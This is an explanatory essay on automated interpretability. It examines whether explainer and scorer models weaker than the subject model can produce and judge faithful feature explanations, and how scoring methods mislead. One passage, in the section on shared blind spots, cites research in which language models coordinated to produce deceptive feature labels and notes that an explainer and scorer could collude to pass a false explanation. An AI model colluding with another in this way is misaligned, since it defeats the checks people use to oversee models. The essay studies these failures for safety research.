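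That leaves a difference of 20 percentage points between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B. With a sample of 500 neurons, chance accounts for only about four points either way, so the larger model may really have cleaner neurons. But the 90% is a share of poles, so a Qwen neuron with a different meaning at each pole counts as clean twice. For example, the second neuron in the invented two-neuron layer from the introduction was at 3 for ships and −3 for contracts, which gives it two meanings but only one per pole. Cammarata warns that the exact share depends on how many weak activations an auditor includes and on what counts as one thing.

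### The critics

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. Mowshowitz considers the essay good evidence that more neurons have a central concept than researchers had thought, but not evidence that anyone will soon solve interpretability. Ball is more hopeful, though he cautions that Cammarata may be wrong about his finding or about what it means.

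Nanda's other objection is that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does and still miss what it does in combination with others. His example, as Hindustan Times reports it, is a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, too many for an explainer to inspect. Nanda's objection is close to the 2023 worry about the listener who understands A and B but misses "if A then B". Cammarata instead expects understanding to get easier as it accumulates. He compares it to a crossword, in which every solved word limits what the neighbouring words can be. Nobody has yet explained a large language model completely enough to find out which of them is right.

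One of Cammarata's own examples shows why a simple neuron may still need a capable explainer. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that was mostly active on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and some web addresses written in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until he translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, and found "pr" words there too. An explainer that can't read Base64 or Bengali would miss this very short explanation and report three unrelated functions. Cammarata writes that calling a neuron polysemantic is often more a claim about the observer than about the neuron. If so, the 90% figure for Qwen3-32B depends partly on the explainer, and a weaker explainer would probably get a lower figure for the same neurons.

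A very capable explainer can also find a pattern where there is none. Ball invents a neuron that is active on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that they might all be products of Italy. An ingenious explainer could find a similar link for almost any list. Trying the explanation on new examples helps show whether the pattern is real. Researchers had long believed that one InceptionV1 neuron responded to two unrelated things, cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's explanation is that it detects pointed, V-like shapes. When tested, the neuron was also active on V-shaped flames and pool tables, and inactive on a snail's shell and a dobermann's face. A weaker explainer might never have thought of the V shape, but it could easily run this check once someone had suggested it.

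### Concepts the explainer does not have

The "pr" neuron represents a familiar concept in an unfamiliar form. A more capable model may also have concepts that its explainer lacks. Chess is one of the few domains where researchers have looked for such concepts and tried to teach them, because chess programs have long been stronger than people and can check which move is best.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They divide knowledge into what people and machines both have, what only people have, and what only machines have. They argue that most interpretability research has tried to force everything a machine knows into the shared part. An explainer makes the same mistake when it lacks the right concept and gives a familiar one instead.

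The researchers searched for concepts as directions in AlphaZero's activations. For each one, they looked for the vector v that solves:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to constraints that define the concept

The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, so the vector contains little besides the concept. Some constraints concerned a single position, and others a whole sequence of moves. For the sequences, the researchers also used AlphaZero's search, which examines possible continuations before each move. They wanted concepts that lead to a plan, not only ones that describe the board.

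They then filtered the results twice. To find new concepts, they compared AlphaZero's activations on its own games with its activations on human games, and kept only concepts containing information specific to AlphaZero's games. To find concepts that someone could learn, they tested whether another AI agent with no prior knowledge of a concept could learn it and use it in a task.

Each remaining concept was turned into a set of chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters, including former world champions. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with the rook and continue on the kingside. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. By its evaluation, no other plan keeps its advantage. The grandmasters tried to solve puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves on the second attempt,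 and their comments showed that they understood the plans.

The study is direct evidence that a weaker player can learn concepts from a much stronger one. The new concepts were often combinations of known chess ideas that went against traditional principles, which fits the argument that one can build a difficult concept from simpler parts. But the study had only four players and compared each with their own earlier performance, so practice with this kind of puzzle may account for some of the improvement.

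The design also favoured success. The teachability filter removed any concept that the other AI agent couldn't learn, so we can't tell from the study how many of AlphaZero's concepts humans could learn. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters partly because AlphaZero's knowledge might be just beyond what such players can work out themselves. An average club player might have learned nothing from the same puzzles. If so, the threshold does depend on the subject, and an explainer can be somewhat weaker than its subject but not much weaker.

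The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than verbal explanations. Schut and colleagues note that communicating such knowledge may require new language, and they avoided the problem by relying on the players' ability to generalise from positions. An explainer in the standard pipeline has to write a short text. It might learn a new concept from the passages but have no word for it. The scorer, which receives only the text, would then have to learn the concept from a sentence or two.

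### Do models share their concepts?

If different models represent the world in much the same way, an explainer may rarely meet a concept entirely foreign to it. The blogger tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (November 2026), claims that weaker models can therefore interpret larger ones. The claim builds on the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they learn. The post opens with a party game in which players describe a secret word using only 33 permitted words, and usually succeed with words like "chocolate" or "salt". But the partner already knows what chocolate is, so the game shows that a small vocabulary can point to a concept both players have, which is easier than conveying a new one.

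The hypothesis itself has some experimental support. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, tested whether one language model can use another's activations in place of its own. They gave one model a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is", and took the activation vector h that a second model had computed for "France". They converted it with a simple formula:

h′ = s × R × h

R is a rotation and s is a single number that adjusts the scale. The researchers calculated both directly, without further training of either model. When they replaced the first model's activation for "Germany" with h′, the model's answer could change from "Berlin" to "Paris". Across 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, the median success rate was 41%. It was 55% when they used the first model's own activation for "France", so h′ worked about three quarters as well.

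Much of the shared structure seems fairly simple. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the 256 most important dimensions of each model's activations, the rotation retained a median of 74% of its accuracy. In another experiment, an activation from another model helped a model recall 18% of the facts it had stored but couldn't otherwise retrieve. A weaker model may therefore be able to do more with a stronger model's activations than with its own, at least when the relevant knowledge is already in its weights.

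This doesn't yet show that a weaker model can explain a stronger one. Answering "Paris" is a different task from describing what makes a feature active. More importantly, the experiments concern facts that the receiving model has stored, such as the capital of France, while the capability gap matters most for things it hasn't learned. A rotation will convert any vector, including one for a concept that only the stronger model has, but the weaker model may be unable to use the result. To test this, researchers could choose facts that only the larger of two models has learned and check whether the smaller one can use the activations for them.

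## Scoring an explanation when the scorer is weaker than the subject

A correct explanation can get a low score if the scorer is too weak to apply it. The explainer looks for a pattern in passages that all contain it, while the scorer gets a written description of the pattern and has to identify which new texts show it.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The simulation score is the correlation between the activations p that the scorer predicts for each token and the true activations a:

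simulation score = cov(p, a) / (σₚ × σₐ)

The covariance cov(p, a) measures how much p and a rise and fall together, and σₚ and σₐ are their standard deviations. Perfect predictions score 1 and useless ones score about 0. The score depends only on the pattern, so predictions of 1, 2 and 3 still score 1 if the true activations are 10, 20 and 30.

Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to produce an answer for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that a good explanation mainly has to separate the texts where a feature is active from those where it is not, because an SAE feature is at zero most of the time. In detection, the scorer therefore answers yes or no for a whole passage:

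detection score = ½ × (share of activating passages marked yes + share of non-activating passages marked no)

The first share is the sensitivity and the second is the specificity. Their average is the balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Some researchers instead report the AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating passage above a random non-activating one. If the scorer only answers yes or no, the two measures are equal.

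Fuzzing applies the same idea to tokens. Every passage contains an activation of the feature, but a program marks the right tokens in some passages and random inactive tokens in others:

fuzzing score = ½ × (share of correct markings accepted + share of wrong markings rejected)

In an example from Paulo and colleagues, the explanation concerns the tight end, a position in American football. One passage has "tight end" marked, and another has "about" marked in a sentence on coaches. A scorer could do well in detection just by noticing that a passage is about football, but that doesn't help in fuzzing.

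Paulo and colleagues also proposed two scores that don't require the scorer to answer questions. Surprisal scoring measures how much easier a passage x becomes to predict when a language model has read the explanation z instead of a fixed, irrelevant one z₀:

information value = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

A good explanation helps a language model predict the text of activating passages more than that of other passages. Embedding scoring converts the explanation and passages into vectors and checks whether the activating passages lie closer to the explanation. Both scores depend on a model's understanding. A language model that can't recognise a faulty proof will probably predict its text no better after reading that the proof is faulty, and an embedding model may place all proofs, faulty or valid, close together. In their tests, a larger embedding model did not significantly improve the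 scores, though they consider the method under-investigated.

### How a false explanation can win

Suppose a feature is active only on proofs that contain an invalid step. Explanation A, "proofs with an invalid step", is true. Explanation B, "proofs", is false because the feature is inactive on valid proofs. A weak scorer distinguishes invalid from valid proofs with 60% accuracy, and proofs from other texts with 98% accuracy. The non-activating passages are a random sample, and 10% of them are valid proofs.

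Using A, the weak scorer accepts 60% of the activating passages. It correctly rejects 60% of the valid proofs and 98% of everything else:

specificity = 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.942

detection score of A = ½ × (0.60 + 0.942) ≈ 0.77

Using B, it accepts 98% of the activating passages. It also wrongly accepts 98% of the valid proofs, but they make up only a tenth of the non-activating sample:

specificity = 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.884

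detection score of B = ½ × (0.98 + 0.884) ≈ 0.93

The false explanation ranks first because the weak scorer can apply it almost perfectly and the test contains few texts on which that explanation is wrong. It no longer ranks first if all the non-activating passages are valid proofs. A second scorer, which recognises invalid steps with 95% accuracy, ranks the true explanation first on either set of passages.

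| Scorer's accuracy on invalid steps | Non-activating passages | Score of A (true) | Score of B (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Random, 10% valid proofs | 77% | 93% |
| 60% | Valid proofs only | 60% | 50% |
| 95% | Random, 10% valid proofs | 96% | 93% |
| 95% | Valid proofs only | 95% | 50% |

With the random sample, a scorer needs about 89% accuracy on invalid steps to score A above B. It needs about 97% if valid proofs make up only 1% of the sample, which is probably still a higher share than in ordinary web text. The weak scorer would rank A first only if about two thirds of the non-activating passages were valid proofs.

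Passages like these, which resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, are called hard negatives. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a feature in Gemma 2 9B that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which activated a separate feature. The description "words beginning with 'sta'" is therefore slightly too broad, and only hard negatives containing "state" would reveal that.

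A developer doesn't need a capable model to find hard negatives. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) used passages where the feature was inactive but another feature with a similar direction in the SAE was active. A program can find such passages from the recorded activations alone. For the invalid-step feature, the nearest neighbours might include one for proofs in general, which would supply many valid proofs. The scorer then has to tell valid proofs from invalid ones, which makes the test fairer, but a weak scorer's scores will cluster near 50%.

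Fuzzing would also expose explanation B, because every token in the passages belongs to a proof and "proofs" gives the scorer no reason to reject any marking. But fuzzing can miss other errors. If the feature is usually active on the word "therefore" after an invalid step, the explanation "the word 'therefore' in proofs" could score very well on fuzzing without mentioning validity.

A weak scorer does more damage if the developer also uses its scores to train the explainer, as Choi and colleagues did and Paulo and colleagues suggest. With the weak scorer and random negatives, training would always reward "proofs" over the true explanation, and the explainer would learn to avoid any concept the scorer can't apply.

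### Correcting for the scorer's errors

If a developer knows how often the scorer makes mistakes, it is sometimes possible to work out how good the explanation is. The calculation uses a quantity called J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing, and the detection score equals ½ × (1 + J).

Suppose a share u of the activating texts and a share v of the non-activating texts fit the explanation. Someone who applied the explanation perfectly would get a J of u − v, which is the explanation's own J. The scorer marks as fitting a share s of the texts that fit the explanation and a share t of those that don't, so the scorer's J is s − t.

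Now assume that the scorer's errors depend only on whether a text fits the explanation. The scorer then says yes to these shares of the texts:

activating texts: u × s + (1 − u) × t = t + u × (s − t)

non-activating texts: v × s + (1 − v) × t = t + v × (s − t)

The observed J is the first share minus the second:

observed J = (u − v) × (s − t) = explanation's J × scorer's J

The developer divides the observed J by the scorer's J to remove the effect of the scorer's weakness and recover the explanation's J. In the test with only valid proofs as negatives, the weak scorer's J on explanation A is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.2. The observed J is also 0.2, so the corrected value is 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, which means A is a perfect explanation. For B, the scorer's J is 0.96 and the observed J is 0, so the corrected value is 0.

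The division also magnifies random error. With 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, the weak scorer's observed J has a standard error of about 0.07. Dividing by 0.2 raises this to about 0.35, which makes it hard to tell an excellent explanation from a mediocre one. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so getting back to 0.07 takes about 25 times as many, or 2,500 of each kind. A scorer with 95% accuracy has a J of 0.9, and dividing by that barely changes the error. Paying for a better scorer may therefore cost less than giving a weak one more texts.

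The scorer's J is itself an estimate. If the developer measures it on another 100 texts of each kind, the true value could still plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.34. Correcting an observed J of 0.2 would then give anything from 0.6 to more than 3, although J can't exceed 1. If the scorer is guessing, its J is 0 and no correction is possible.

The assumption about errors can also fail. The weak scorer wrongly judges that 40% of valid proofs fit explanation A, but makes this mistake on only 2% of other texts that don't fit it. The observed J on the random sample is 0.54, and dividing by the 0.2 from the harder test gives an impossible 2.7. A developer therefore has to measure the scorer's J on a mix of texts comparable to the sample.

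Measuring J requires someone who can apply the explanation. For explanation A, a mathematician would have to label a sample of proofs as valid or invalid. Such labelling can be worthwhile when experts can label a sample but not score every feature. However, the same scorer had a J of 0.2 on one explanation and 0.96 on the other, so the developer can't reuse one measurement for every feature. In some fields a program could make labelled texts, for example by inserting errors into valid proofs, though these errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Nobody can supply labels for a concept that only the subject model has.

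A similar rule holds for simulation. If the scorer's predictions follow the true activations only through the explanation, and the relationships are linear, the observed correlation is the explanation's own correlation multiplied by a factor for the scorer. The results of Choi and colleagues fit this rule. When they replaced their trained scorer with an untrained one, the average scores for machine and human descriptions both fell to about 62% of their original values, so the ranking stayed the same. In the proof example, the ranking reverses because the factor differs greatly between the two explanations.

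### Scores vary even with a fixed scorer

Dividing by a small J would matter less if scores were otherwise precise. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much they depend on choices that researchers often treat as minor. The subject models were Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. For each, the researchers aimed to score about 250 features per condition, and varied:

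- the corpus, using general web text, cleaned web text, Wikipedia and computer code;
- the random draw of ten passages from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly;
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini;
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation;
- the type of SAE.

They then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each choice, in percent:

| Subject and score | Corpus | Random draw | Explainer | Wording | Type of SAE |
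|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |

The random draw accounted for about half the variation in simulation scores. (For Pythia, the paper's main text gives 59%, but its detailed breakdown gives 50%.) For one Pythia feature, five draws led to almost identical explanations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the test passages caused the difference. The detection score was 0.65 for all five draws.

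The simulation results may exaggerate the problem. Averaged over all Pythia features, the simulation score ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. With 239 features, independent chance variation would move the average by only about 0.02, so something probably changed for all features at once. The researchers define simulation as a prediction for each token, which may give steadier scores, but in their printed prompt they ask for one number per text.

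They also calculated how consistently each score separates one feature from another:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 if each feature's score is the same in every draw. Across the five draws for Pythia, it was −0.02 for simulation, 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing, all poor by the study's threshold of 0.5. A developer who kept the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores would keep a largely different ten from one draw to the next.

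Detection in this study used up to ten activating passages and ten random negatives per feature. On a test of that size, a scorer with 60% accuracy would give the corrected J a standard error of about 1.1, which is larger than the difference between the scores of a useless explanation and a perfect one.

Rewording an explanation hardly changed its simulation and detection scores, with ICCs between 0.82 and 0.93, so the scorer was evidently responding to meaning. Fuzzing's ICCs were only 0.24 and 0.27. That is unfortunate, because fuzzing is one of the few tests that would expose "proofs" without specially chosen negatives. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which the researchers acknowledge may make the scores look more robust to wording than they are. A weaker scorer might also depend more on familiar wording.

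van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout, so they could not measure how much a change of scorer would add. Their two explainers were of similar capability, so the small share for the explainer says little about a capability gap there. They do note, in a summary of earlier work, that smaller scorers give lower detection and fuzzing scores. The checklist they recommend to other researchers covers the corpus, the sampling, the number of draws and the explainer, but leaves out the scorer.

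### Two models score each other

Delisle and Tan came closer to testing the scorer. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write explanations and Mistral-Small-24B score them, then swapped the roles. The scorer read one explanation and one excerpt at a time, and the researchers calculated an AUROC by comparing its probabilities for "yes" and "no". The eight subject models ranged from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 9B.

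| Features and negatives | Qwen explains, Mistral scores | Mistral explains, Qwen scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random features, random negatives (average of eight subjects) | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Random features, hard negatives (average of eight subjects) | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Most important GPT-2 features, random negatives | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Most important GPT-2 features, hard negatives | 0.41 | 0.63 |

On randomly chosen features with random negatives, the arrangement in which Qwen wrote the explanations scored higher for all eight subjects. The difference disappeared with hard negatives, which require finer distinctions. A developer who compared the two arrangements only on the easier test would have missed this.

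For the GPT-2 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions, the order reversed and the gap was much larger. The explanations did slightly worse than guessing with Mistral as the scorer, but seemed moderately informative with Qwen. These features are unusual. Delisle and Tan found that most of them help reconstruct a single dominant direction in the activations and differ from one SAE training run to the next.

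The arrangement also affected the size of the effect under study. When the researchers removed the dominant direction before training the SAE, the AUROC for GPT-2's most important features rose by 0.26 with Qwen explaining, but by only 0.05 with Mistral explaining. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.20–0.31 and 0.01–0.09, do not overlap.

Swapping roles changes both the explainer and the scorer, so either could cause the difference in results. Researchers could separate the two effects by having both models score both sets of explanations, including their own. Qwen and Mistral are larger than every subject in the study, so the difference shows that results can depend on the pair of models even when neither is obviously too weak. The size of the effect when the scorer is weaker than the subject is still unknown.

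### Good scores for features without a pattern

Some features are active on a mixture of unrelated passages, and no short explanation is true of them. A useful score should be low in such cases. Kim and colleagues tested whether three measures meet this standard, using 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each explained every feature. The measures were detection, fuzzing and the embedding score, and Llama also served as the scorer for the first two.

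Three interpretability researchers then sorted the features into five categories, including "well-explained" and "noisy activation", for features with no coherent pattern. Each researcher assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on those judgments labelled the rest. To check the results, a study author and Claude Opus 4.8 separately labelled 233 features without seeing the researchers' answers, and the author then settled the final labels.

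By this standard, a rule based on automatic measurements and default thresholds identified only 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well explained. The three researchers identified between 67% and 87%. Llama 3.1 70B is stronger than Gemma 2 9B, so a capable scorer did not prevent the failure, possibly because a vague explanation fits most of the activating passages and few of the random negatives.

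However, the rule's default threshold was lenient. It was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 that Kim and colleagues give as the level for guessing, so a stricter threshold might have caught more. The rule also recognised 84% of the well-explained features, while the researchers recognised 55–75%. On a combined measure of accuracy across all five categories, the rule scored 0.36 and the individual researchers scored 0.37 to 0.41. Pooling the three researchers' judgments raised their score to 0.62. The researchers disagreed mostly about how strictly to separate well-explained features from noisy ones, and Kim and colleagues don't claim that their reference labels are the truth.

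A more capable subject would make this distinction harder. An auditor who couldn't read Bengali or Base64 would have called Cammarata's "pr" neuron noisy. When the subject has concepts that the explainer, the scorer and the human reviewers all lack, some features will look noisy to all of them. A low score then won't show whether the pattern is absent or just unfamiliar.

### When the explainer and the scorer share a blind spot

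Kim and colleagues used agreement between the three explainers as a sign of reliability, much as social scientists compare how several people separately coded the same interviews. They caution that models may agree because they share a bias. Suppose each of three explainers overlooks the invalid step in 60% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three overlook it in about 22% of cases. If they have learned from similar texts and fail on the same proofs, all three overlook it in 60% of cases and agree on the explanation "proofs" each time.

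If the scorer shares the explainer's mistake, it may raise the score of a false explanation instead of lowering the score of a true one. For example, a feature might be active on very short proofs, all of them valid. The explainer wrongly believes that short proofs skip necessary steps, so it writes "proofs with an invalid step". The scorer, which has the same misconception, marks 90% of the short proofs and 10% of the longer ones as invalid, giving the false explanation a detection score of 90%.

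Hard negatives don't help, because longer valid proofs are already the hardest ones available. The correction also fails, because the scorer's errors depend on the length of the proof, which is what activates the feature. No text in the test fits the explanation, so the explanation's J is 0 and the formula predicts that the observed J will be 0, but it is 0.8. A mathematician applying the explanation would find no invalid steps, which would immediately expose the problem.

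A model may favour its own explanations when it scores them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, where Llama 3.1 70B scored some of its own explanations, but argue that sorting passages leaves less room for bias than rating the quality of explanations. Results from van der Ben and colleagues suggest that this kind of favouritism may be small. When Gemini Flash scored explanations for Pythia, its own averaged 0.74 on simulation and those from GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.75, while both averaged about 0.64 on detection.

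This comparison can't rule out a misconception that both explainers share with the scorer, because the misconception would raise both averages. Using a scorer from another developer makes a shared misconception less likely, but many developers train on much of the same public text. The possibility of deception is another reason to use separate models as explainer and scorer. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive feature labels, and an explainer and scorer that coordinated in this way could deliberately give a false explanation a high score.

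Human reviewers can pick up a blind spot from the models they are checking. One of the three researchers in the DECODE study read the machine explanations before the activating passages, and later reversed three judgments. Kim and colleagues did not see the same problem with the other two, who usually formed their own hypothesis first. They recommend showing reviewers the passages before the explanations, so that a reviewer can notice that all the active proofs are short before reading that they are invalid. Intervention tests, which change a feature's activation and measure the effect on the subject's output, can provide evidence that does not depend on anyone sorting passages by an explanation.

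## Checks that do not depend on the scorer's understanding

Researchers can test an explanation's predictions about the subject model by experiment instead of asking a scorer to apply the explanation. If researchers explain a feature as detecting proofs with an invalid step, they can write a new proof with such a step, run the subject model on it, and check whether the feature activates as it should. They can also raise the feature's activation, or replace it with its value from another text, and check whether the subject's output changes as the explanation implies.

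### Writing the tests and judging the results

Someone still has to write the test texts, and sometimes to judge the output. To test the explanation "proofs with an invalid step", a developer could proceed as follows:

1. A language model writes ten proofs with an invalid step and ten valid ones.
2. The subject model processes all twenty.
3. A program records the feature's highest activation in each proof.
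4. The program compares the two groups.

Suppose the explanation is perfect but the model that writes the tests is weak, so that 60% of its supposedly invalid proofs are invalid, but so are 40% of its supposedly valid ones. The feature will be active on 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, so the explanation's observed J will be only 0.2, the same as with the weak scorer.

The weak model's mistakes in writing test examples can also make a false explanation look true. Suppose it tests the explanation "proofs" by writing ten proofs and ten recipes, but the feature actually responds to errors like algebra mistakes. If seven of the proofs happen to contain an algebra mistake, the feature will be active on those seven and on no recipes, and the developer will wrongly conclude that it responds to proofs.

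Writing a test can be much easier than scoring one. A weak model can take a valid proof from a textbook and change a plus sign to a minus sign, even if it could not find such an error in an unfamiliar proof.

Interventions often need a judge as well. If the developer raises the feature's activation while the subject is writing a proof, the subject might start making invalid steps, which a weak judge would overlook. The developer doesn't need a judge if the explanation implies that the subject will output a particular word, because a program can check for that word.

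### The 2023 tests of GPT-4's explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied both kinds of test to GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8.

For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for texts that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 decided whether each text fit the explanation. In a manual check, more than 95% of the test sentences were valid, and the researchers excluded the wrong and ambiguous ones.

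On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the texts that fit its explanation, and only 50% of the texts that activated it fit the explanation. One neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this high-scoring group, explanations with higher simulation scores did not tend to do better on the test (correlation −0.1).

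Random test texts seldom expose an explanation that is too broad, and Huang and colleagues calculated how seldom for the simulation score. OpenAI used five strongly activating texts and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and the explanation says "2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share p of the corpus does, the probability is:

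1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

When one text in a thousand contains "2001", the scoring has about a 0.5% chance of catching the error, but a test writer who starts from the explanation will include "2001" straight away.

For the interventions, the researchers used prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as "The year after Y is". If a group of neurons represents the year, copying their activations from a run where Y is 2000 into a run where Y is 2023 should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. Other prompts covered numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though those chosen for numbers did somewhat better.

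A much simpler method worked far better. The researchers picked the neurons whose activations most closely tracked the concept in the test inputs. This requires a list of examples and a program, but no explainer. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

A capability gap does not explain these results, because the explainer was stronger than the subject model. They may reflect the choice to explain individual neurons, since Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. Vague wording also makes explanations hard to test. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contained the phrase "related to". For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" may or may not cover mozzarella, so the test writer partly decides what the explanation means.

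### Describing what a feature does to the output

The texts that activate a feature may not reveal its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on sentences about business and competition and makes war-related words more likely. Together, the activating texts and the effect suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

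They had GPT-4o mini describe features from lists of output tokens. One method calculates the list directly from the weights:

w = W × LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before producing its output, and W converts the result into one number per vocabulary token. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest numbers and the 50 with the lowest. The other method amplifies the feature on 32 short random texts and lists the most affected tokens, much as Paulo and colleagues did.

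The subject models ranged from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. To test whether a description captured what activates a feature, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the average activation was higher for the first five. To test whether it captured the feature's effect, they had the subject write texts while they amplified the feature, then while they amplified each of two random features. GPT-4o mini then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

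Ordinary descriptions scored higher on the activation test and output-side descriptions on the effect test, often by wide margins. For Gemma 2 2B, combining them improved scores on both tests by 6–10% over the best single method. Even so, the judge picked the right texts only about 66% of the time for features in the residual stream and 45–50% for features in the feedforward layers.

The same study shows that a test writer doesn't always need to be capable. Some SAE features appear dead because no text in the corpus activates them. The researchers tried to activate a sample of these in Gemma 2 2B with sentences that Gemini wrote from the output-side descriptions and token strings that a program assembled from the lists. They succeeded for 62% of the features in the running state and 9% of those in the feedforward layers. In 73% of the successful cases, a start-of-text marker followed by a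 single token was enough, while Gemini's sentences worked in only 12%. The program had about ten times as many attempts per feature, but each one took very little effort to write.

### Agents that run the experiments

An agent can use the result of one experiment to choose the next. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent of the same name, built around OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 first reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes four candidate explanations. It then writes a test text for each candidate, sees how strongly the text activates the feature, and accepts, rejects, revises or retests the candidate.

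A single reading of the passages produced the explanation "English negative contractions using 'n't'" for one feature of Qwen3-4B. SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". A much weaker model could have written these two tests, so experiments may help a weak explainer correct overly broad explanations.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with single-pass explanations, also written by GPT-5, on ten features in each of four layers. Generative accuracy measures whether new texts written from the explanation activate the feature. Predictive accuracy measures how well the explanation predicts activations on existing texts. The figures below are averages over the four layers.

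| Subject | Generative accuracy, single pass | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, single pass | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Generative accuracy rose much more, which is partly expected because SAGE selects explanations using the same kind of test. The measure also favours narrow explanations. If a feature is active on ten different words and the explanation names only one, every text written from the explanation may still activate the feature. The scores do not decline steadily as the subject model gets larger, but the researchers used a different kind of feature dictionary for Qwen, so size is not the only difference between the subjects.

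Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, addressed the problem of narrow explanations. Their agent, DAFI, uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to describe what activates a feature, what the feature promotes in the output, and how the two are connected. The explainer also writes near misses, texts that fall just outside the explanation. The input score combines the two results:

input score = 2 × A × B / (A + B)

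A is the share of texts meant to activate the feature that actually activate it, and B is the share of near misses that do not. If ten words activate a feature and the explanation names only one, A will be high, but near misses containing any of the other nine will activate the feature and lower B.

On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI had an input score of 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. On a separate score for describing the output, it reached 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for the amplification method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. DAFI had an advantage because it uses these same scores to revise its explanations for up to ten rounds. It also used about 760,000 tokens of text per feature, while the amplification method used about 5,000.

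The three descriptions depend on a language model's judgment to different degrees. The explainer writes the texts for the input score, but the subject's activations determine the result. For the output score, a judge decides which promoted and suppressed tokens fit the description. The connection between the two ends is scored entirely on a judge's view of whether it is sensible. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 87% of the pass-or-fail decisions about outputs and 80% of those about connections. Both judges are far more capable than Gemma 2 2B, so their agreement doesn't show how well a judge weaker than the subject would do.

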